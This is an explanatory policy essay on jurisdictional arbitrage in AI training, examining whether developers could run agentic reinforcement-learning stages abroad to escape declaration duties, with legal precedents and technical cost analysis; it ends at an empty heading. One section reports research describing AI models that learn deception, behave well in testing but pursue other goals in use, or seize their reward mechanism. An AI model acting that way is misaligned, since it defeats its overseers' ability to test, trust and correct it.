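# Jurisdictional arbitrage in where AI training stages are run

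## The problem: training in one country, selling in another

Jurisdictional arbitrage means lawfully placing an activity in one country to avoid another country's rule, while still benefiting from that other country's market. Companies have long used it to lower their taxes, and shipowners use it when they register vessels in Panama or Liberia. Writers on AI policy worry that AI developers will do the same with training, the long computation that turns data into a working model. A trained model is a file of numbers, so a developer can make it in one country and easily move it to others, as *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out, although the legality of the training may differ between countries.

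The training at issue teaches a model to act as an agent, pursuing a goal over many steps with software tools and little human help. Some researchers want developers to notify an authority when they train a model this way. Whether such a duty could still work if developers moved the training abroad depends partly on what the training involves.

### How developers make a model

A large AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The model's weights are the numbers that record those strengths, and training adjusts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into stages.

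In pretraining, the first stage, developers train the network on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, from which it learns a broad base of information. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model". Post-training then refines the base model, using less computing power and much more human labour. One method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, such as a large collection of radiological images. Another is reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards the model's good outputs and penalises the bad ones, and the developer adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The score can be based on human preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

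In practice, developers overlap the stages, and they alternate between post-training methods and tests until the model meets its specification. Different companies sometimes carry out different stages, and some developers rent computers from specialised providers. Finally, the developer combines the model with other software and either offers it to customers or keeps it for its own staff (internal deployment).

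### What makes a training stage agentic

Much reinforcement learning for language models involves one prompt and one answer. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) treats this as a single-step decision problem. The model gives an answer a, which receives a score r(a), and the episode ends. The model is trained to maximise the expected score, E[r(a)].

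In agentic reinforcement learning, an episode has multiple steps. At each step t, the model sees only part of the world's state sₜ and takes an action aₜ, such as writing text or calling a tool like a search engine. The state then changes in ways the model cannot fully predict, and the model acts again. The goal of training is now to maximise E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], the expected sum of the rewards R over all the steps, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The model may receive a reward only when it completes the task, or partial rewards along the way, for example whenever a program passes one of its tests.

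Suppose a model has to fix a software bug. It reads the files, edits one, runs the tests, gets an error message and tries something else. A rollout is one such attempt, recorded so that the developer can update the model from it. The model learns from its own attempts, whereas in supervised fine-tuning it would imitate attempts from elsewhere. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes a method that diagnoses what went wrong in failed attempts and generates new tasks aimed at those weaknesses for the next round.

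An agentic training stage is a part of training that teaches a model to pursue goals by acting, usually through reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks with tools. The category has no sharp boundary. Training a model to write a proof in one long answer is not agentic, but it becomes marginally so if the model also learns to call a calculator twice along the way. Any law on agentic training would have to draw a line somewhere, and a developer close to that line could redesign the stage instead of moving the stage to another country.

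### Why some people want the stage declared

The case for singling out this stage starts with the argument by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, that capabilities such as deception could emerge from reinforcement learning. They also describe several ways its goals can go wrong. The developer may specify a goal that can be interpreted in unintended ways. The model may behave well throughout training and testing, then pursue a different goal in use. It may also gain control of the mechanism that assigns its reward. They propose a technical remedy, a non-agentic system that explains the world without acting in it.

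In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that tests are unlikely to uncover dangerous tendencies in sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should therefore forbid developers to build such agents and control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting. An inspector who cannot trust an examination of the finished product has good reason to ask how the developer made it. Josh Joseph and Seán Boddy, whose paper the Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarises, would regulate agency itself, with limits that vary by field of use and a hard ceiling above them.

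A declaration duty, which is milder than any ban, requires a developer to tell an authority that a training run is planned, under way or finished, and what it consists of. The United States had a similar rule from October 2023 to January 2025. Executive Order 14110 required companies to notify the government before a frontier training run and to share the results of safety tests, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The order applied to runs of more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a lower threshold for some biological models, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). Those triggers depended on the size of a run and, for biology, its data, not on whether the training taught a model to act.

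A duty to declare agentic training stages would have to cover the content of the training. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a far stricter version of this idea, in which inspectors verify that medium-scale training runs use only approved methods. Declaring only that a stage used reinforcement learning would achieve little, because reinforcement learning is a standard part of post-training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that training records could in principle reveal its use, but says that this fact alone may not be very useful. A useful declaration would probably have to describe the tasks, tools and rewards. Developers tend to regard these as trade secrets, so a more informative declaration would give them a stronger motive to avoid the duty.

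### What counts as arbitrage

*Decoding Jurisdictional Arbitrage* (Palan, 2025) contrasts financial arbitrage, which profits from a price difference between two markets, with jurisdictional arbitrage, which exploits mismatches between legal systems. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) traces regulatory arbitrage, the wider category, to the gap between a transaction's economic substance and its legal treatment. This fits AI training well, because the same weights behave the same way wherever the last weeks of training took place, and only their legal treatment differs.

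Apple is a famous example from tax. In 2013, a US Senate subcommittee concluded that the company had set up two Irish affiliates so that they were tax residents of neither Ireland nor the United States. Palan stresses that this kind of arbitrage uses compliance strategically and breaks no rules.

The term originated in debates about offshore finance but is now used much more widely. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, finds little agreement on what it covers, and complains that using it to mean any legal avoidance encourages the fatalist view that all regulation is futile. It is therefore useful to distinguish arbitrage strictly from related practices.

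Evasion breaks the law. *Certified Safe* (2024) discusses developers who under-report the computing power they plan to use so that they can train above a reporting threshold without permission. This would be evasion in any country with such a threshold. Some of the writing on AI offshoring conflates evasion with arbitrage. In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023) imagines a firm that wants to produce election misinformation that its home country forbids. It works through a holding company in Bermuda, an algorithm licensed from Ireland and a data centre in Brazil, and sends the profits to Guernsey. The example shows how many countries a single AI business can span. But Nussbaum models the scheme on money laundering, which is a poor guide to what a large company with lawyers and a reputation would do openly.

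Legal scholars use the term "avoision" for conduct in the grey area between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, give three tests for it: the conduct complies with the letter of the law, runs contrary to the law's intent, and makes economic sense compared with obeying. In one of their examples, seed producers responded to the European Union's regulation of genetically modified organisms by using radiation and mutagenic chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that fell outside the legal definition. Moving training out of the EU is one of the strategies that Yew and colleagues foresee under the EU's AI Act. They present these strategies as hypotheses, since the Act was new and they found little documented avoision of it.

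Ordinary offshoring differs from arbitrage in motive. A developer may train abroad because electricity is cheap there or because a data centre has room. If it would have chosen the same place had the laws been identical, this is not arbitrage, even if a declaration duty no longer applies as a side effect. The authority at home loses the same information in both cases, but the remedy differs, because lightening the duty would not bring back a developer who left for cheap electricity.

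Finally, regulatory competition occurs when governments change their rules to attract business. In the late nineteenth century, New Jersey wrote lenient company law to attract incorporations, and Delaware copied it. A government could court AI developers in the same way, but arbitrage can happen even when no government is trying to attract them. A country may lack a declaration duty simply because nobody there has proposed one. Tshilidzi Marwala, in the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), compares developers to merchants who docked a few miles along the coast to avoid a king's tax, and argues that the danger exceeds normal regulatory competition because avoiding safety rules can itself become a competitive edge. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects governments to face a trade-off between the risk of arbitrage and the risk of fragmentation, in which national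 regimes diverge.

Still, arbitrage is not always wrong. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that exploitable loopholes sometimes lead to socially beneficial innovation. A badly drafted duty might cover a university group that trains a harmless agent to sort its own files, and the group would do no damage by using a partner's computers abroad. Rules can also conflict. If one country requires a full description of the training tasks and another forbids releasing the confidential records they are based on, a developer subject to both may have to move the work to avoid breaking one of the rules.

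### The argument in five premises

Suppose a developer's home country, A, requires developers to declare agentic training stages. The developer pretrains a base model in A and copies the weights to a rented data centre in country B, the host country, which has no such requirement. It runs the agentic stage there, copies the new weights back to A, and sells the finished agent in country C, a market country that also requires declaration. Customers in C get the same model they would have got if all the training had taken place in A, but no authority has received a declaration.

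Whether the developer has broken the law depends on how A and C wrote their duties. If each country's duty covers only training on its own territory, neither applies to the developer. A duty can also apply because of other facts, such as the company's nationality or a sale to residents, and then the developer's silence may be unlawful.

The argument that declaration duties will fail generalises from this example:

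1. The developer can separate the agentic training stage from the rest of training and move it at tolerable cost.
2. A suitable host country with weaker duties exists.
3. The law of the home country and of the market countries does not reach back to a stage that the developer ran elsewhere.
4. Avoiding the duty is worth more to the developer than the cost of moving.
5. The authorities will not find out about the stage, or cannot enforce the duty if they do.

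Therefore developers will move their agentic stages, and the duties will fail.

Two of these premises need more precision before the later sections test them. The cost in premise 4 includes more than the bill for computers. In *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), Elizabeth Pollman asks why companies do not engage in more arbitrage, given its benefits, and cites earlier work that points to legal, professional, ethical and political constraints as well as the expense of arranging the transaction. How AI developers weigh these constraints and expenses was an open question when *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) called for analysis of how far businesses would go to avoid oversight. Developers have an interest in the answer. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured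 Deregulation* (2025) disputes that warning's assumption that safety rules slow developers down prohibitively.

Premise 5 matters most where premise 3 is false. A developer that the law of A and C does not reach has nothing to hide, and discovery would at worst prompt those countries to change their rules. If their law does cover the stage in B, a developer that keeps quiet about it is engaged in evasion rather than arbitrage, and the duty is only as effective as the authorities' ability to detect the run and punish the developer for not disclosing it.

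## What brings a training run under a country's law

A country's law covers an activity when some fact, which lawyers call a connecting factor, ties the activity to that country. For example, the activity may have happened there, or a company from there may have carried it out. The argument's third premise is that the laws of the home and market countries do not apply to a stage run elsewhere. That is true for some connecting factors but not for others.

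No general treaty lists the factors a country may use to justify applying its law. The rules are customary, meaning they grew out of what states do and tolerate from one another, as Ryngaert explains in *International jurisdiction law*. In the classic case, *Lotus* (1927), a French steamer collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. The Permanent Court of International Justice found that the prosecution did not breach international law, and remarked that states have wide discretion to apply their laws to acts abroad. Ryngaert thinks this is more permissive than what states do. They usually rely on one of a few accepted principles, which a Harvard research project set out in 1935. No principle outranks the others, so several countries can have a valid claim over the same training run.

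### Making a rule and enforcing it

A country is often allowed to make rules about conduct abroad, but it is rarely allowed to enforce them there. ASIL's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), a guide for American judges, describes enforcement as the ability to "induce or compel compliance or to punish noncompliance". Country A can order its own company to declare a training run in country B, but it cannot send inspectors into the data centre there unless B agrees. Ryngaert warns that without such cooperation, a rule about conduct abroad may have no practical effect.

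However, authorities can often enforce the law without acting abroad. If the developer has offices and bank accounts in A, the authorities there can fine it and demand its records. In 2013, American investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft objected that the warrant did not extend to Ireland, and an appeals court agreed. Congress then passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they keep it. A host country can resist such demands. In 1980, largely in response to American competition cases, Britain passed a law that lets ministers forbid companies to give documents to foreign authorities.

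Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer estimate in *Global AI Governance* that only a handful of states are powerful enough to enforce their digital rules abroad. Other states will find it much easier to regulate the local businesses that deploy a model than the foreign company that developed it.

### The connecting factors

**Place of the conduct.** Where conduct takes place is the least controversial factor. A German who drives in France, for example, must obey French speed limits. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, an influential 1987 summary of the law, extends this factor to conduct that takes place in a country "wholly or in substantial part". When an act crosses a border, the country where it begins and the country where it is completed can both claim jurisdiction over it. It is unclear how small the local part can be. Ryngaert describes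 a foreign bribery case in which an American court relied on emails that had only passed through a US server. He finds this troubling because people cannot foresee which countries' laws such a connection will subject them to.

**Nationality or seat.** A country may regulate its own nationals wherever they are, a principle Ryngaert calls largely uncontested. An American company that bribes an official in another country breaks the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, even if every meeting and payment took place abroad. A company's nationality normally depends on where it is incorporated, though in some legal systems it depends on where its managers run it from. Several states now use this principle to make locally incorporated firms check for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their operations abroad.

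**Effects.** A country may apply its law to conduct abroad because of the effects at home. If foreign manufacturers agree abroad to raise prices, for example, customers in the importing country pay more, so that country may want to punish the cartel, while the exporting country may tolerate it. American courts have applied competition law to such agreements since 1945. The newer Restatement, as extracted in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, recognises jurisdiction over conduct with "a substantial effect" in the country. The older one also included conduct merely intended to have such an effect. Such competition cases caused repeated clashes between the United States and Europe in the late twentieth century.

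**Sale or use in the country.** A government can refuse entry to a product because of how it was made. The European Union regulates companies that place timber on its market, and the United States bans imports made with forced labour. These rules are market-access conditions, which sellers must meet to sell in a country, wherever the product comes from. Formally, the country regulates only the import or sale on its own territory, but foreign producers change their behaviour to keep their customers. Ryngaert notes the objection that rich countries use such rules to impose their preferences on poorer ones, but the rules have met less protest from other governments than he would have expected.

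**Origin of the equipment.** A country may claim jurisdiction over a training run because the equipment is based on its technology. This factor has the weakest footing in international law. When the Reagan administration tried in 1982 to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology, the European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and the administration withdrew the measure within months. But the factor can be effective when one country controls supplies that others cannot replace, and the United States now uses it for advanced chips.

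Another recognised principle gives a state jurisdiction over foreign acts directed against its security, such as counterfeiting its currency. A government alarmed by AI might invoke it, but would have to explain how an ordinary commercial training run was directed against its security.

Extraterritorial rules, which apply to conduct outside the country that made them, are now common. The UN's International Law Commission, in *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014), attributes this partly to increased travel and the growing number of multinational corporations. A declaration duty that still applied when a developer trained abroad would therefore have precedent.

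### The presumption against extraterritoriality

A particular statute may cover less than international law allows a country to regulate. Congress can legislate for conduct abroad, but under the presumption against extraterritoriality, American courts read a federal statute as applying only inside the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise.

The leading modern case is *Morrison v National Australia Bank* (2010). Foreign investors who had bought the bank's shares in Australia sued in New York over an alleged fraud at its Florida subsidiary. For decades, lower courts had allowed such suits if the wrongful conduct took place in the United States or had a substantial effect there, two tests that *Extraterritorial Effects of State Law* (2012) describes. The Supreme Court rejected both tests, finding no sign in the Securities Exchange Act that its ban on fraud applied abroad.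 The investors argued that the deception had happened in Florida, but the Court held that the ban focused on purchases and sales of securities in the United States, and these investors had bought theirs in Australia.

Courts now ask the same two questions about other federal statutes. They ask whether Congress clearly extended the statute abroad and, if it did not, whether the conduct the statute focuses on took place in the United States. The second question could decide whether a declaration duty applies. If the duty focuses on the training run, a court could treat a run on computers in B as foreign conduct and find that the duty does not apply. If it focuses on the sale of an undeclared model, a sale in the United States is domestic, wherever the developer trained the model. Congress could avoid the problem by adding a sentence stating that the duty covers runs abroad.

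### Google and the servers outside Illinois

The idea of moving servers to escape a law is older than modern AI. Yew and colleagues cite 1998 testimony in which Robert Litan doubted that any agency could discipline website operators who moved their servers offshore. They also cite a case in which Google argued that a state privacy law did not apply to it because of where its conduct took place.

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to obtain written consent before it collects a person's fingerprint, voiceprint or scan of face geometry. Lindabeth Rivera and Joseph Weiss alleged that Android phones had automatically uploaded photographs of them from Illinois to Google Photos, and that Google had immediately scanned their faces to make templates for recognising them. Google replied that it had done nothing in Illinois. It argued that any violation occurred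 where the scan took place, and that the plaintiffs had not alleged that this was in Illinois.

In *Rivera et al v Google, Inc* (2017), the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois agreed with Google that the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act does not apply outside Illinois. State law presumes that Illinois statutes do not apply elsewhere, and nothing in the Act overrides that presumption. To decide whether the case fell within the Act's reach, Judge Edmond Chang applied an Illinois Supreme Court test, under which the events must have taken place "primarily and substantially" in the state. Relevant facts include where the plaintiff lives, where the harm occurred, where the parties sent and received communications, and where the company carried out its policy. The plaintiffs lived in Illinois, and the photographs came from there. Even proof that Google had scanned the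 photographs elsewhere "would not necessarily be dispositive", the judge wrote. He denied Google's motion to dismiss and left the question until the parties had gathered more evidence.

The judge never had to answer that question because Google later won on the ground that the plaintiffs had not shown a concrete injury, according to Blank Rome's *Lessons from Rivera*. His earlier ruling therefore establishes only that distant servers do not defeat such a claim at the outset. The law firm Duane Morris reports that a court in a similar case against YouTube also held that a headquarters and servers outside Illinois were "not dispositive".

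Other defendants have done better, especially those that did not deal directly with the people whose data they used. IBM had built a dataset of facial measurements from a million photographs on Flickr. A Microsoft contractor in Washington state and an intern in New York each downloaded it, looked at some of the pictures and decided they did not suit their projects. Two Illinois residents whose photographs were in the dataset sued Microsoft, pointing out that it might have stored encrypted pieces of the file in a Chicago data centre. In *Vance v Microsoft* (2022), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington found this link to Illinois "too attenuated and de minimis" and ruled for Microsoft. It distinguished *Rivera* because Google had allegedly reached into Illinois to collect and scan the pictures itself, whereas Microsoft had received finished data from IBM.

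The same plaintiffs sued Google for using the IBM dataset, allegedly to improve its facial recognition technology. Of these disputes, this one is the closest to AI training. A federal judge in California dismissed the claim in March 2024 because the complaint did not connect Google's conduct to Illinois, as Biometric Update's *Google’s BIPA extraterritoriality dismissal provides key lessons* explains. After the plaintiffs rewrote the complaint, the judge told them at the next hearing that they had probably alleged enough, but that the case would be over if "nothing important with the dataset happened in Illinois", according to Courthouse News' *After setbacks, Google privacy suit moves forward*. She let part of the claim proceed in December 2024, and Google then settled, CADE Project's *Google settles biometric privacy lawsuit over facial recognition dataset* reports. Because of the settlement,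 no court decided where the training had legally taken place.

In May 2026 a federal appeals court gave server location much more weight than Judge Chang had. Illinois customers had telephoned John Hancock, a financial company that used Amazon's cloud service to handle the calls and check callers' voices. Amazon's servers were in Virginia, the firm that analysed the voices was in Georgia and John Hancock was in Massachusetts (ABA Banking Journal, *Third Circuit affirms dismissal of BIPA claims against Amazon and Pindrop*, 2026). The customers complained that the trial judge had looked at where the servers were instead of where the people harmed were. The appeals court replied that his emphasis "was spot on" (Beecher Local, *Biometrics privacy law’s territorial reach limited, appeals court says*, 2026).

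These rulings can be reconciled by looking at whether the company dealt directly with people in Illinois. If it did, as Google allegedly did through its phones and photo service, judges were reluctant to let the location of its servers decide the case. If it did not, they looked at where its staff and machines were. An agentic training stage usually involves no dealings with the public, since the model is trained on tasks in software. If a declaration duty, like the Illinois Act, did not say whether it covered conduct outside its territory, a developer with its staff and computers in B would have a strong defence. The comparison is imperfect, because the Illinois Act protects individuals who live in a particular place, while a declaration duty protects the public in general. That difference probably helps the developer, because there would be no local victim.

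### Hard cases

The factors are simple enough when a company does everything in one place. AI developers rarely do.

Suppose the engineers stay in A and write the tasks, choose the rewards and start the run over the internet on a cluster in B. Both countries can claim that a substantial part of the conduct took place on their territory. The Illinois cases give A's claim some support. In the Microsoft case, the court considered where the contractor and the intern had worked, and in the Amazon case, the judges noted that no Amazon employee in Illinois had access to the voice data. A could remove the doubt by defining the regulated act as directing a training run. The developer would then have to move the engineers as well to escape A's law.

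A developer might also generate rollouts in several countries and update the weights in one. If the duty applies where the update happens, the developer can choose that country and ignore the other countries' rules. If any part of the run is enough, every country involved can demand a declaration, including one that hosted 1% of the rollouts. In criminal law, states commonly claim jurisdiction over a cross-border offence when any one of its elements took place on their territory, and each state defines the elements for itself. Ryngaert argues that the offence must still have a genuine connection to the state. A law could require a minimum share of the computing, but a developer might then spread the rollouts thinly enough to stay below the minimum everywhere except in a country with no duty.

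Nationality is a less reliable basis for jurisdiction if a subsidiary incorporated in B owns the run. The law treats parent and subsidiary as separate persons, so a duty on A's companies does not automatically bind the subsidiary. A can extend the duty to foreign companies that its nationals own or control, as the American embargo on Cuba does, or it can require the parent to report what its subsidiaries do. Reporting is less likely to anger B, because the parent is plainly A's company and need only supply information it can get from a business it controls. Neither approach works if the developer also moves the parent company out of A.

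Some models are never sold. A developer might use an agent internally to write software or design chips, and only the results would cross the border. A duty triggered by sale would not apply. A duty triggered by use might apply if employees in A operated the agent remotely, but the developer could instead have employees in B operate it and email the results. Yew and colleagues foresee a similar manoeuvre under EU rules, in which a person outside the EU uses a model's output to make a decision that affects people inside it. The developer could then argue that only a human decision had entered the EU. In theory, a country could regulate the imported work as the United States regulates goods made with forced labour. Customs officers can trace a shipment of cotton to a region with difficulty, but it would be even harder to establish which model had helped write a piece of software. Nationality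 is the better factor here because a home country can require its companies to declare their training runs whether or not they sell anything.

Published weights cause the opposite difficulty, because the model may be in use everywhere while its developer has no customers. Suppose a company in B puts the weights on a website where anyone can download them. Ryngaert doubts that a country may regulate foreign online material simply because its residents can open it, since the publisher cannot know every law in the world. German and English courts ask whether the publisher targeted people in their country. A free download in a widely spoken language may not meet that test. A country can still regulate local businesses that build products on the model, as Hacker and colleagues recommend. But those businesses did not train it, so they can declare only what the developer chose to reveal.

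The last case is a data centre outside any country's land. On the high seas, a ship falls under the law of the country whose flag it flies, so a developer could register a floating data centre in a state with no declaration duty. It has less freedom closer to shore, because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives a coastal state full sovereignty up to 12 nautical miles out, and jurisdiction over installations for economic purposes up to 200. A developer cannot choose where to register a spacecraft as freely as a ship. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 gives jurisdiction over an object in orbit to the state that registered it. Only a state that launched the object, arranged the launch, or provided the territory or facility for it may register it. The treaty also requires governments to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. A developer with its seat in A would gain little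 from either location if A's duty applied to its companies everywhere.

### When the location of training matters

The table is written from the perspective of a country that wants a declaration but does not host the computers. It omits equipment origin, which works the same way in every case. The country has leverage over the run if the developer depends on equipment that the country controls.

| Case | Place of conduct | Nationality or seat | Effects | Sale or use |
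|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers at home, cluster abroad | Yes, if directing the run counts | Yes | Doubtful before release | Yes, once on sale |
| Rollouts in several countries, weights updated in one | Depends on which step the law names | Yes, for the home country | Doubtful before release | Yes, once on sale |
| Foreign subsidiary owns the run | No, if its staff are abroad too | Yes, if the law covers subsidiaries | Doubtful before release | Yes, once on sale |
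| Model used only internally abroad | No | Yes, for the home country | Possibly, through the work product | Probably not |
| Weights published by a foreign developer | No | No | Possibly, if harm follows | Local businesses only |
| Data centre at sea or in orbit | Flag, coastal or registry state only | Yes, for the home country | Doubtful before release | Yes, once on sale |

The location of training is decisive when a legal duty depends only on where the conduct happens, particularly if the law defines that conduct as computation. A developer can then escape the duty by renting computers in a country without it. A law could instead apply based on a run's effects, which do not depend on where the computers are. But effects are a poor basis for a duty to give notice of a training run, because an undeclared run may have no measurable effect on anyone until the model is in use.

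A law based on a developer's nationality or on its sales in a country applies wherever the computers are. To avoid it, the developer would have to move its legal seat abroad or give up the market, and both are much bigger decisions than where to rent chips. The developer's home country can require notice before a training run begins. A country where the developer only sells can require an account of the finished run as a condition of sale, but it has little power over the developer before it offers a product there. A law that used both factors would cover every developer that is based or sells in the country, but it would still miss a foreign developer that kept its agent for internal use or gave the weights away.

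## Which training stages can be moved, and at what cost

The argument's first premise is that a developer can separate the agentic training stage from the rest of training and move it at tolerable cost. Companies already separate it routinely. In 2026 the American coding-tool company Cursor trained its agent Composer 2 on top of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its improvements came from post-training alone, according to SemiAnalysis, a firm that covers the chip industry. Moving the stage to another country is a further step, and the cost depends partly on how much data the parts of the stage exchange.

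### How the stage runs

Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, describe training software with three parts. An inference service runs copies of the model, a trainer changes the weights, and an orchestrator passes data between them. Together they repeat a cycle:

1. The orchestrator hands out tasks to the copies. Each copy works in a simulated environment, for example a sealed-off virtual computer that contains a software project with a bug. The attempt ends when the copy submits a solution or reaches a limit, which was 200 turns for the software tasks in INTELLECT-3.
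2. A scoring program grades each rollout. For a bug fix, it can run the project's own tests. Where no automatic test exists, another model may act as judge.
3. The trainer compares several rollouts of the same task and adjusts the weights to make the actions in the better ones more likely. In a common method, each rollout counts by its advantage, Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄, where rᵢ is its score and r̄ is the average score of the group. If one attempt in four succeeds and scores 1 while the others score 0, its advantage is 0.75 and theirs is −0.25. If all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.
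4. The copies receive the new weights, and the cycle starts again.

While the trainer processes one batch of rollouts, the copies of the model can generate the next with slightly outdated weights. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small model in *INTELLECT-2* and found that it learned just as well with weights up to four updates old. Because the method tolerates delay, the copies can be far from the trainer.

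The copies that generate rollouts also do most of the computing. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating rollouts takes over 70% of the elapsed time in agentic reinforcement learning. In INTELLECT-2, the copies used about 4.5 times as much computation as the trainer, or roughly 80% of the total.

### What has to cross the border

A developer could move the whole stage to the host country, or keep the trainer at home and move only the attempts.

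| What travels | Whole stage moves | Only the attempts move |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Out once | Out once |
| Tasks and environments | Out once, plus later additions | Out once, plus later additions |
| Rollouts | Stay in the host country | Back home in every cycle |
| Updated weights | Stay in the host country | Out in every cycle |
| Finished weights | Back home once | Already at home |

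A model with one trillion parameters (weights), stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits per second can transfer it in about 27 minutes. Real transfers can take longer. Jiang and colleagues give 87.5 minutes for a model of this size between two of Amazon's cloud regions. That delay is still trivial if the whole stage moves, because the file crosses the border only twice in a stage that may last weeks.

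If only rollout generation moves, sending the updated weights could delay every training cycle. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters whose copies take about 45 seconds to generate a batch of rollouts. The rollouts are very small files, but the updated weights come to 16 gigabytes. Sending the weights takes 1.3 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, a speed found inside data centres, and 128 seconds at 1 gigabit per second. Links between regions typically carry 1 to 10 gigabits per second.

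Engineers have largely solved this problem by sending only the weights that changed. Most weights change too little in each update to alter their rounded, stored values. Jiang and colleagues found that only 0.6% to 1.2% of the stored values changed per update in six models. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes compressed updates of "a handful of gigabytes" for a model with 1.04 trillion parameters. A 5-gigabyte update would take four seconds on the 10-gigabit link.

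Pretraining involves more data. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At roughly four bytes of text per token, that is about 59 terabytes, 30 times the size of the weights file in the example. The 10-gigabit link could still carry it in 13 hours, so the volume of data would not stop a developer from pretraining abroad.

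The greater difficulty with pretraining is that its chips have to exchange data often. Groups of chips process different parts of the data and normally combine their results after every batch. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a batch takes 4 seconds to process and 60 seconds to synchronise over the public internet, so the chips would be working only 6.25% of the time. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model may run a thousand times for each update, and the machines that generate the rollouts send back only text and scores.

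The trainer still needs fast links if it occupies many chips. For a model with 32 billion parameters, each part of the trainer has to share 128 gigabytes of proposed changes with the others, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026). A developer that moves the whole stage therefore needs a data centre in the host country with fast links between its chips, but only an ordinary connection to its home country. Kryś and colleagues warn that developers may increasingly be able to spread training over many small sites, which would make it harder to monitor, as do Scher and Thiergart in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024).

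A declaration duty that applied only where the trainer updates the weights would be especially easy to avoid. The developer could move just the trainer, which does the smaller part of the computing, and keep the copies at home.

### Runs across several sites

INTELLECT-2, published in May 2025 by the start-up Prime Intellect, was an early public test of reinforcement learning across the world, using a model with 32 billion parameters. Anyone with suitable chips could join and generate rollouts, while the trainer stayed on one trusted cluster. The company checked samples of the rollouts because a stranger might cheat by substituting a smaller model. Sending out the 62 gigabytes of weights took 14 minutes on average. In the shorter of the two main experiments, enough checked rollouts for the next update arrived about 22 minutes after the weights went out. Each update took the trainer about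 the same time, so its chips were rarely idle.

INTELLECT-2 was only slightly better than QwQ-32B, the model it started from. Its score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a programming test, but fell from 83.4 to 81.5 on a test of following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that QwQ-32B had already had extensive reinforcement learning, which left less to gain. Kryś and colleagues cite a later evaluation in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, though it is unclear whether distributed training was the cause. The run shows only part of what an agentic stage requires, because the model trained on mathematics and programming problems, not on long tasks with tools.

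Its successor, INTELLECT-3, did learn to search the web and repair software. It has 106 billion parameters and scored 90.8 on the same mathematics contest. Prime Intellect trained it over two months on a single cluster of 512 chips, although the training software could have run across several clusters. This suggests that using one site is simpler when a developer can get enough chips there.

Composer 2 is a closer precedent for a large commercial developer. Cursor used AI chips in three regions and ran the simulated environments on ordinary processors in four. Copies of the model generated rollouts in the United States and Europe. Training continued even though some of the supporting services failed partly or completely during the run. On Cursor's own test of realistic programming work, the score rose from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2, although some of the gain came from extra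 pretraining on code. Ruan and colleagues say the job was spread out because no single region could host everything it needed. Cursor has shown that an agentic stage for a very large model can run on two continents at once, though there is no sign that it was trying to avoid a law.

The loss of efficiency can also be small. Ruan and colleagues trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters across as many as four regions in North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific, and came within 9% of the speed of an ideal single data centre. Because they could rent cheaper chips with ordinary connections, they processed 1.21 to 1.59 times as much text per dollar as on reserved clusters with fast links. These models were much smaller than Composer 2. A company may also split the work to use spare chips in a second data centre (*TensorHub*, 2026).

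### How much computing the stage takes

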